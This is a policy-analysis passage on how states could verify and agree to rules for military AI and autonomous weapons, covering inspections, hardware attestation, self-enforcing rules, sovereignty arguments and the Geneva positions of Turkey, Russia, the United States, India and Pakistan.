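**Inspecting control stations** can show whether a cancel button works, how many operators a unit has and what its written procedures require. Altmann wants states to accept inspections of bases and let observers attend military exercises. If observers see 12 operators run an exercise with 400 drones that react independently to events, they can reasonably doubt that a person approves each attack. A successful demonstration proves only that the system can wait for approval, because the unit could use a different setting in war.

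States have long experience with on-site inspections of conventional forces, including under the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but much less with inspecting AI. CSET's *AI Verification* narrows the task to determining whether a machine such as a drone contains AI and which functions the AI could command. Inspectors might check whether a weapon's firing circuit stays physically open until a radio receiver gets a human command. This would be stronger evidence of human control than a menu setting, though a technician could rewire the circuit. The CSET report notes that researchers have proposed few practical verification mechanisms.

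A trusted third party could avoid most of the conflict between transparency and security by examining secret material and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that no spy had infiltrated it. Infiltration is a reasonable concern, since it happened to the inspection teams in Iraq. International bodies already do this kind of work for nuclear and chemical weapons, and the practice is well established, but none of them has a mandate to inspect military AI.

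**Cryptographic proofs from hardware** are a newer idea for checking compliance. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can issue a signed statement about which code it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this method "near-term". Cloud companies already sell the basic technology but have not built it into the services that give customers access to AI models, and a regulator could realistically require it within two or three years.

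A military could use such a statement to show that its targeting software was the version it had tested. The statement would not show that the tests were good, that an officer read the evidence or that the operator had left the approval setting on. A rival would also have to trust the maker of the chip. The United States and China would each have reason to doubt a statement from the other country's chips.

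*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six largely independent methods for checking large AI projects. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in a system based on these methods, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

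Their study covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and a drone may need only one modest processor. Other recent research has the same gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) monitors the connection between a data centre and the outside world, while *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips but excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. These methods would be more useful for decision-support systems that run in data centres than for the weapons themselves. Even there, a few hundred targeting queries could go unnoticed among millions of ordinary ones.

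Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for immature technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres and chip factories as "currently deployable", although it cites a warning that the strictest audits, with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible. But access is a riskier substitute at a military headquarters, where an inspector could see other secrets.

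Checking compliance through **whistleblowers and intelligence** requires no new technology. One engineer could secretly change the settings on a drone, but an army that planned to fight without human approval would have to write orders and train its crews, and many people would know about it. Kallenborn suggests looking for such plans in intercepted communications and military doctrine. After a battle, investigators could also examine wrecked drones. A drone without a specialised AI chip probably wasn't autonomous, although finding such a chip proves little.

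Human sources can reveal what machines can't, such as an order to ignore the approval screen, but nobody can rely on them. The United States learned of important parts of Iraq's hidden programmes only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source, so other countries can't judge the accusation. Open societies are also easier to watch. The story of the Chinese ship reached the public through four anonymous American sources, and a similar mistake in China might never have become known abroad. The United States would therefore have more reason than China to demand formal inspections.

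Better analysis software may not solve these problems either. Daley points out that it would help inspectors detect violations, but would also help them infer other secrets from the same data. In the simplified model, both *t* and *a* would rise.

### Rules that states keep for their own sake

Some rules may need little or no verification because they are self-enforcing, meaning that a state benefits from following them even if its rival doesn't. A rule requiring internal logs is one example, because an army can learn from its own logs even if its rival keeps none.

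Human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons mostly fits this description too. A promise of human control becomes harder to keep when it covers more than the launch. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to Su and colleagues. "Informing" could include warning systems, where faster software is tempting and outsiders can see very little.

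A state's interest can also differ from the interests of people within it. Complete logs help an army learn, but a commander who ignored a warning would be better off without them. Self-interest doesn't guarantee good testing either. The Pentagon benefits from knowing whether its weapons work, yet it cut the staff of its independent test office. A government may underrate a rule's benefits, especially when some of those benefits go to its neighbours.

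The table divides the three measures into narrower rules because most of the measures combine something a state would do anyway with something it could gain by cheating on.

| Rule | Does a state benefit from keeping it alone? | When cheating would pay | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep internal logs | Yes | When officials want to hide their own mistakes | Little, without access |
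| Deposit hashes outside the military | Usually | Before a deliberate attack that the state plans to call an accident | Whether hashes arrive, but not whether they cover everything |
| Open records after an incident | Only if they clear the state and reveal few secrets | When the records show an order to attack | A refusal is obvious; a forgery is harder to detect |
| Require human approval for planned strikes | Usually, because there is time to catch errors | When commanders want to strike more targets with fewer staff | Staffing and procedures, if the state admits inspectors |
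| Require human approval in fast combat | Often not | When a faster force would win | Very little until the fighting is over |
| Test systems realistically | Yes, though governments may cut costs | When a state wants to field a weapon before its rival | Whether tests take place, if observers attend |
| Share test methods | Yes, if it makes a rival's systems safer | When a state wants credit for tests it hasn't run | Whether a description arrives, but not whether it is accurate |
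| Publish failure rates | Sometimes | When a flattering number would win trust or deter an attack | A sample of tests, if observers can choose the conditions |

States have the strongest reasons of their own to keep internal logs and test realistically, so an agreement on these two measures could begin without inspections, although it would reassure a rival only modestly. Requiring human approval for planned strikes also mostly benefits the state that does it, since a state rarely loses a battle by spending a few hours rechecking a building or a ship's cargo.

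The advantage of cheating while a rival complies would be greatest in fast combat between equally matched states. Even a state that wanted to comply might cheat in such combat for fear that its rival already was. A ban is unlikely to survive that fear if it depends on a software setting the other side cannot see. States could instead agree on conduct that each side can observe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

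## Whether such rules limit sovereignty

A government might refuse to give up what a rule limits even if rivals could perfectly verify each other's compliance. The argument's fourth premise is that audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency don't take away any sovereignty worth keeping. Sharma and Vishnoi don't go that far, but they want governments to stop presenting regulation as a constraint on sovereignty. Governments use "sovereignty" to mean several things, and the three measures affect some of them much more than others.

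### Four things called sovereignty

Suppose a state builds patrol drones that can fire on boats, and its neighbours propose a treaty containing the three measures. The foreign minister might object that no outsider may impose law on the country. This objection concerns legal power, a state's authority to decide which obligations it accepts. The head of the navy might care more about freedom of military action, because drones that wait for an officer could lose a fight. The intelligence service would want to protect secrecy, since logs and test results reveal what the drones can detect. The industry minister might worry about control over technology, if local companies had to write their software to foreign standards or foreign inspectors could copy it.

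A state's legal sovereignty is separate from its practical control over its military. A state that freely signs the treaty keeps its legal power even though its navy responds more slowly. Buying all its drones abroad leaves a state with little control over the technology, even if it has signed nothing and has complete legal freedom.

Brookings (2017) found a similar mixture in the American debate over joining the League of Nations after the First World War. It divides the dispute into questions of authority (whether membership was compatible with the US Constitution), autonomy (whether it reduced the country's freedom of action) and influence (whether it would help or hinder the country in practice). Critics of treaties tend to leave out influence, but a state that accepts a limit can gain some say over what its rivals do.

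| Measure | Freedom of military action | Secrecy | Control over technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Hardly affected | Kept, if the logs stay at home | Companies must build in logging |
| Logs opened after an incident | Hardly affected | Sensors, tactics and sources at risk | Investigators may need a working copy of the model |
| Human approval of planned strikes | Some delay | Kept, unless inspectors visit | Designers must include an approval step |
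| Human approval in fast combat | Could cost a battle | Kept, unless inspectors visit | Designers must include an approval step |
| Published test methods | Hardly affected | Hints at what testers left out | Hardly affected |
| Published test results | Enemies may learn how to defeat the system | Weaknesses exposed | Poor results could hurt exports |

Legal power has no column because a state that consents to any of these measures is using that power.

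### The Wimbledon case

The classic statement of this view is in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921, Germany refused to let the Wimbledon, a British steamship chartered by a French company, carry munitions through the Kiel Canal to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it, so Britain, France, Italy and Japan took Germany to court.

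The court rejected Germany's argument that the right to refuse such cargo was an essential part of a neutral state's sovereignty, which the state could not give away in advance. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". It noted that warships of countries at war had passed through the Suez Canal under a similar treaty without anyone thinking this violated Ottoman neutrality.

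By the same reasoning, a state that promises to keep logs or let an officer stop its drones remains fully sovereign. But the court conceded that the treaty restricted Germany, and it never asked whether the restriction was worth accepting. A navy that expects to lose ships because of a veto rule can therefore still object to the rule, even though the government had every right to sign it.

The case is also a poor example of free consent, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war and under threat of renewed fighting. If a powerful supplier pressed a small state to accept the supplier's rules, that state would be under similar but much milder pressure.

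In the same judgment, the court said that judges should read a clause narrowly if it limits a state's sovereign rights and its meaning is in doubt, although they may not override its plain words. Later courts have given this principle less weight, but governments still have an incentive to argue for the narrowest reading. If a treaty on military AI says only that systems must be "auditable", a state could claim that it complies by letting its own engineers read the design documents.

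### Sovereignty as standing among states

*The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995) takes a broader view of what states gain from agreements. It describes sovereignty as the status of a recognised participant in the organisations and agreements through which states manage their common affairs. According to the publisher's summary, the main pressure on states to keep their promises is the need to remain a member in good standing, because sanctions are costly and governments rarely manage to coerce one another.

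On this view, a state that refuses all rules on military AI also gives up some sovereignty, since it will have less say in what the rules become. The Geneva talks partly support this. The United States and Russia were able to remove traceability from the text because they took part in the talks.

Others doubt that standing has much force. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, describes the rival views that only material power matters between states and that international rules work only when they serve states' self-interest. In 1996 the political scientist George Downs and two colleagues objected to Chayes and Chayes. They argued that states usually keep their agreements because most agreements require little more than those states would have done anyway, and that agreements requiring more need enforcement.

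The critics' argument is more convincing for the strongest powers. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban and lost no influence as a result. Standing probably matters more to a country like India, which wants a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and presents itself as a voice for developing countries. An appeal to reputation might therefore sway India even though it would not sway the United States or Russia.

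### A rule can stabilise because it constrains

Constraints often produce stability, though Sharma and Vishnoi treat "stabilising" and "constraining" as competing descriptions. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement calmed encounters between American and Soviet ships because it barred captains from aiming their guns at each other, and without that restriction it would have given them no reason to relax.

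A rule requiring human approval reassures a neighbour only if it stops some attacks that would otherwise happen, and a duty to open records reassures a rival only if the state keeping them can no longer hide embarrassing ones. Some arrangements, such as a hotline or a shared radio channel, help without limiting anyone much, and internal logs come close to this. But they leave a state free to do most of what its rival fears.

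The fourth premise is therefore wrong as worded. The measures leave a state's legal power intact but can take away military speed and secrecy that it has good reason to want. A more defensible claim is that a state gains more than it loses, though whether this is true depends on the state and its rival.

Suppose that a state avoids harm worth *o* because its own forces follow the rule, and further harm worth *r* if its rival follows the rule too. The rule costs the state *c* in speed, secrets and money. If the state thinks its rival will comply with probability *q*, joining is worthwhile when:

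*o* + *q* × *r* > *c*

or, rearranged, when *q* is greater than (*c* − *o*)/*r*. The numbers in this table are invented.

| State | *o* | *r* | *c* | Result if the rival complies | Result if the rival cheats | Joining pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong military power | 5 | 5 | 8 | +2 | −3 | 60% |
| Smaller state that buys its AI abroad | 2 | 8 | 3 | +7 | −1 | 12.5% |
| State facing a faster rival | 4 | 20 | 18 | +6 | −14 | 70% |

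All three states gain if everyone complies, yet they need very different amounts of trust before they should join.

Strong military powers have the most secrets and the most advanced technology to protect. Dawn reports that they resist regulation because they fear it would reduce the technology's advantage on the battlefield. But their own forces also cause some of the danger. The false report about the Chinese ship was an American mistake, and the United States would have benefited from a rule that made its analysts check such reports, whatever China did. American ships and aircraft operate close to rivals all over the world, so the United States has more chances than most countries to start a fight by accident.

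A smaller state that buys its AI abroad has little control over the technology to lose to such rules. *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, a law review article, lists several meanings of sovereignty, including a state's actual capacity to decide its own policies without regard to outsiders. A buyer may already lack that capacity. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises five regional consultations on military AI that the governments of Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held in 2025. Participants said that companies decisively influence these systems through their design, data, testing and maintenance after delivery. They also described wide gaps between states in expertise and infrastructure.

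A standard could give a small buyer more control. A navy that orders six drones can't easily make a large manufacturer hand over its test reports, but the manufacturer would have to do so if every customer's law required it. The navy could then find out, for example, that nobody had tested the drone in the heavy rain common on its coast.

Badly written rules could weaken the buyer's position. If the standard required tests that only a few rich countries could run, it would shut out new manufacturers and leave buyers more dependent on the existing ones. Logs stored on the manufacturer's servers could also show a foreign company, and perhaps its government, where the drones fly and what they attack. To prevent this, the standard would need to require that the buyer hold the logs and decide who may read them.

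**A state facing a faster rival** depends most on whether the other side complies. Suppose the rival's drones can choose a target and fire in one second, while the slower state's drones need ten. Requiring both sides to wait 30 seconds for an officer's approval would remove most of the rival's advantage, but if only the slower state waited, it would be much worse off than before. It could reasonably support the rule in principle but refuse to sign without good evidence that its rival would comply.

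Al-Monitor (2026) mentions a recent example, European withdrawals from the mine ban treaty over Russian threats. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had given up a weapon that Russia, which never joined the treaty, had kept. They still had the legal power to leave, and they used it to regain the freedom of action they had signed away. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. A government therefore has to leave before the fighting starts, and in a crisis its neighbour could take the notice as preparation for war.

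A treaty on military AI could reduce this problem by letting a state suspend a particular duty towards a rival that had broken that duty, without abandoning the whole treaty. But the state would first need convincing evidence of the violation. If the rival had broken a duty to keep a human veto in fast combat, there might be no such evidence until the battle was over.

### Turkey, Russia and the United States

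Governments have raised all four kinds of sovereignty in Geneva, and Turkey raised them all in one statement on September 4, 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the wording with "must" but did not accept that it reflected settled customary law. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. It can bind states that never signed a treaty, so Turkey's concern about legal power was serious, and the Wimbledon judgment doesn't resolve it.

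To protect freedom of action, Turkey said the text did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A weapon could still navigate and defend itself within limits a person had authorised. Turkey added that states could continue legitimate research and industrial work, and did not have to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Turkey is a major exporter of armed drones, so its code is a commercial asset as well as a military secret.

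Drafters could accept the condition on source code without giving up much. A log can identify a model by its hash without containing the model. A state can describe how it tests drones in smoke, or show an observer that the cancel button works, without releasing any code. A conflict would arise later if investigators wanted to experiment on a working copy of the model, though the owner could run it for them while they watched.

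However, Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one. Because this objection is to the treaty itself, a clause protecting source code would not remove it.

Russia and the United States relied more on the argument that law already exists. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia cited an earlier paper of its own saying the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. That would preserve almost all of Russia's freedom of action, but other states would keep the same freedom, including to build drones that Russia might fear.

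The American position is closer to Sharma and Vishnoi's than it first appears. According to a United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the US delegate proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, both to inform work on an instrument and as a useful "confidence building and transparency measure" in their own right. The United States therefore accepts that disclosure can reassure other states but objects to being obliged to disclose.

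Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states do not have to choose between a treaty and nothing, because political declarations and guidance can also influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. He would probably take the American offer seriously. He is right, but a state that discloses voluntarily chooses what to disclose, and it can stop during a crisis, when its rivals most want the information.

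### What India would have to change

India is more open to a treaty than the states that flatly oppose one. In March 2024 its ambassador told the expert group that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control "as a matter of principle", but that states needed to do much more work before they could usefully negotiate one on autonomous weapons (Ray, 2024, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*). India could meanwhile support a politically binding instrument based on the group's existing guiding principles.

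India has moved a little since then. It opposed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in November 2025 India (2025) voted for a new one in the Assembly's disarmament committee and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. At the September 2026 meeting, it still asked for more deliberation, while many other states wanted to start negotiating. In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, counts India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the "key opponents of negotiations".

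Sharma and Vishnoi are asking India to change its view of timing and legal force more than its view of the principle. The November decision to leave the form of an instrument open until 2028 suits India's present position well, because India does not have to choose yet.

Some of India's caution comes from its geography. It told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", and it borders both China, which is stronger, and Pakistan, which is weaker. In the table above, India would fit the row for a state facing a faster rival in relation to China, and the row for a strong power in relation to Pakistan. India would see a rule that limited it and Pakistan but not China as a bad deal.

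India has reasoned in a similar way about landmines. In November 2025 it abstained on a resolution about banning anti-personnel mines, though it said in its explanation of votes that it supports a world without them. It prefers a CCW protocol that takes account of states' legitimate defence needs, "especially those with long borders". Under that protocol it has stopped making mines that detectors can't find. So India accepts limits on how it builds a weapon more readily than a ban on having it. The three measures would also let states keep their weapons, which makes this precedent mildly encouraging for Sharma and Vishnoi.

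Control over technology is another concern. In June 2026, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting that rules for military AI must not entrench technological divides and should ensure "equitable access" for developing countries, NDTV reported. He also wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to respect national jurisdictions and operational realities. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the New Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, similarly calls for India to uphold humanitarian law while protecting its technological independence and readiness. Technology controls restricted India's access to nuclear and missile technology for decades, so it could reasonably ask whether a testing standard would become another such control.

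The human veto may be the hardest of the three measures for India to accept in a treaty. In September 2025, India (2025) questioned the phrase "context appropriate human control & judgement" and noted that the group had already agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. RSIS reports that several states found the longer phrase ambiguous. A veto that specified who can stop which action, and at what stage, would be clearer but also more restrictive.

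Test transparency would be an easier starting point for India. At the September 2026 meeting, India asked for a forum where states could discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home and exchange good practice. It also sends the UN an annual report on its conventional arms. Sharing test methods would build on this request and this reporting, and would not require India to change its position on a treaty.

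### Rules as protection for the weaker party

Pakistan sees more to gain from binding rules. In 2021, it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that advanced conventional weapons and technologies, combined with strategic capabilities, were eroding strategic stability in South Asia. It complained that its proposals for a balance of conventional forces had been deliberately delayed. Pakistan later called for a CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and pointed to its own proposal for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. It has also urged a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations, according to *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*, a report by the state news agency APP.

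Pakistan wants rules on more than weapons that fire by themselves. In another statement, it said the scale of the problems from military AI called for a "holistic multilateral response". Such a response could include the decision-support systems that the CCW text mostly leaves out. Pakistan also presented a working paper to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating forum in Geneva.

A weaker state that can't field as many drones as a richer neighbour may be safer if both accept the same limit. Both give up some freedom of action, but the neighbour gives up more. An Indian promise that a person will approve every strike, for example, restricts India but gives Pakistan more control over its own fate.

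Many governments seem to agree. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, and the Philippines told the September meeting that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion. But many of those countries have few or no autonomous weapons, so they would give up little by promising to restrict them. The count is better evidence of how many states hope others will hold back than of how many would accept a serious military disadvantage themselves.

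Singapore, which is also small but has advanced armed forces, drew a different conclusion at the same meeting. It said that many countries see a binding instrument as the "gold standard", but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join. This is a strong objection to the argument from weakness, because a treaty protects a small state from a large neighbour only if the neighbour joins, and the neighbour has the least need to do so.

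Pakistan doesn't always favour limits either. For well over a decade it has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, because such a treaty would lock in India's larger stocks. Like India, it has not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Both governments defend sovereignty when a rule would limit the weapons they rely on, and Pakistan is keener on rules that would limit India's.

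A duty to open records after an accident might still suit both India and Pakistan. When an Indian BrahMos missile landed near Mian Channu in 2022, such a duty would have helped Pakistan and exposed India's launch procedures. If a Pakistani drone strayed into India, Pakistan would have to open its records. Neither government knows in advance whether it will have to disclose records or want to see the other's, so each has some reason to accept the duty as insurance. India has the larger arsenal and may expect to have to disclose more often, in which case it would probably want something in return.
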